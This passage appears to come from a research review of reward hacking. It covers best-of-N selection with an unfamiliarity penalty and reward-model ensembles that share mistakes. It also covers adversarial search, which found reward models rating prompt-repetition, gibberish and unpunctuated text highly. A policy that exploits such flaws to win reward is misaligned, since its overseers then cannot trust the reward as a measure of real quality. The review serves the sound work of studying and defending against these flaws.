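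| Selection by | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

With the reward alone, more samples eventually made the answers worse, and on BIG-Bench Hard almost every selected answer was wrong. The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard.

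The choice of features mattered. When the predictor learned to match a network with random weights instead of the reward model, the penalty alone gave 72.9% on GSM8K at N = 512, close to the result with the reward alone. Predictors with the same architecture as the reward model had roughly half the prediction error of simpler predictors but selected slightly worse answers. The paper's explanation is that they had also become good at predicting the features of unfamiliar responses, which made those responses harder to detect.

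### What the penalty achieves without the reward

On BIG-Bench Hard, the best method was to select the response with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward. This gave 22.1% correct answers, twice as many as combining the penalty with the reward. The same method was also best on MATH-500, by a smaller margin. Adding the reward helped only on GSM8K, by less than a point.

This is evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity shows which rewards are wrong. If it did, subtracting the penalty would remove the inflated rewards and leave the reliable ones, and the combination should beat the penalty alone. On BIG-Bench Hard, the rewards seem to have been misleading even for fairly familiar responses, so selection got worse as the rewards were given more weight.

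The penalty did carry some information about the answers. All three methods must have the same accuracy at N = 1, because there is only one response to choose from. That accuracy can't be much above 17.3%, the best result of the reward alone, so choosing the most familiar of 512 responses was at least about five points better than taking one at random. A predictor trained on school mathematics could help with other subjects because all 512 candidates answer the same prompt, so whatever is unfamiliar about the prompt affects them all and largely cancels in the comparison.

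Formatting probably explains part of the benefit. The GSM8K instructions asked the model to end with its answer in a fixed format, and most of its training responses presumably did. In one example, the reward model ranked a long answer about laundry first out of 1,000, although it contained an arithmetic mistake and ignored the format. The penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. The paper notes that on easy problems most responses contain the right number but some ignore the format, and that the penalty filters those out. A simple format check might have much of the same effect, but the paper compares caution with other sampling rules, not with such a check.

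The experiment gives good evidence that preferring familiar responses can limit the damage from a bad reward model. The evidence that unfamiliarity identifies wrong rewards is much weaker, because the experiment measures the accuracy of the final selection, not the error of each reward.

The paper's theorem assumes that errors in the learned reward depend only on unfamiliar features. In its simplified setting, the learned reward is a + b, where a is the true reward and b is the error. If a and b are independent and have equal variance, half of any high total comes from b on average. The highest total among N responses is about √2 times the highest a, so the response that best-of-N picks has about 71% (√2/2) of the highest true reward available. With a strong enough penalty on unfamiliar features, the shortfall in true reward stays below a fixed limit, while the highest true reward available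 continues to grow with N.

The setting leaves out two of the four cases. Familiar features never cause errors, so no usual response gets a wrong reward. The true reward also doesn't depend on unfamiliar features, so a response can't be better because of something new in it.

### Reward models that share a mistake

Another way to estimate whether a reward is wrong is to train several reward models and measure how much their rewards differ. Unlike a feature distance, this measure is computed from the rewards themselves. Suppose five models all give one response a reward of 2, and give another response rewards of 4, 4, 0, 1 and 1. Both averages are 2, but the standard deviations are 0 and 1.7. A cautious developer can subtract the standard deviation from the average, which leaves 2 for the first response and 0.3 for the second.

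Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles help. They used best-of-N to select summaries and had a larger reward model compare them with the SFT model's summaries. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the comparisons on average. Averaging the scores of five reward models that shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five with separately seeded pretraining raised it to 90%. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average made little difference.

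But the ensembles failed where all the members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the responses were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. These trends appeared in both the ensemble and its members, so disagreement between members did not reveal them.

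Eisenstein and colleagues explain this with an earlier finding that members of an ensemble disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad, but can all extrapolate in the same direction far from the training data. If every model has learned that slightly longer summaries are usually preferred, they will all give a very long summary a high reward.

A distance-based detector should flag a summary of extreme length, but it would be less likely to flag the lists. About 8% of the training responses were lists, so a single list is ordinary. The policy changed how often it wrote them. An operator could detect that change by comparing a batch of responses with the preference data, but not by testing each response separately.

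Li and colleagues raise a more general objection to using disagreement between models as an OOD score. Disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model fits the training data, and this uncertainty shrinks as the data grows. With unlimited data, all the models would agree, even though OOD inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues checked this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that kept a distribution over its last-layer weights instead of a single estimate. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed, and OOD detection got worse until it was about as poor as with a single model.

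Ensembles also take a lot of compute. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), later work reduced this by giving one shared network several output layers, training small LoRA additions, or averaging the weights of several reward models into one. Members that share a network probably make more of the same mistakes, as the difference between Eisenstein and colleagues' two kinds of ensemble suggests.

### Disagreement on ordinary and on optimised responses

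In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts bad responses. They trained the two models on the same preferences with different random seeds, and judged quality with a larger "gold" reward model. On ordinary responses from the SFT model, disagreement had a correlation of only −0.05 with the gold score. On responses from a policy trained to provoke disagreement, the correlation was −0.70, so responses with more disagreement tended to be worse.

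This fits the idea that unfamiliarity predicts error mainly on responses that an optimiser has selected. But Bukharin and colleagues had redefined disagreement as r₁ − λr₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and λ is greater than 1, so a high value already requires a low reward from the second model. The −0.70 correlation therefore partly reflects the second model giving bad responses low rewards, and a neutral measure such as the standard deviation might predict quality less well.

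*Pessimism's Paradox* adds little here. Disagreement among its reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09 as the responses moved closer to the average of the preference data (from a distance of 0.175 to 0.163), but three training conditions are too few to support the paper's claim of significance.

Bukharin and colleagues mainly used disagreement between reward models to search for errors. They trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scored above the SFT average and another scored very low. The method worked against three leading reward models. In 79% to 100% of test pairs, human judges confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher. One reward model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

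Heavy optimisation alone produced far fewer such errors. A policy trained against a single reward model for three times the best number of steps got rewards that were much too high on only about 8% of test prompts. Many of its responses were unusual, with minor quirks such as too much formatting, but they were still good, so their high rewards were not badly wrong.

They then added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an ordinary response preferred over an attack the search had found, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked, and reinforcement learning could run for two to three times as many steps before the policy got worse. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a test on ordinary comparisons would hardly have revealed the improvement. The search can't find responses that both reward models overrate,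 such as the lists and long summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.
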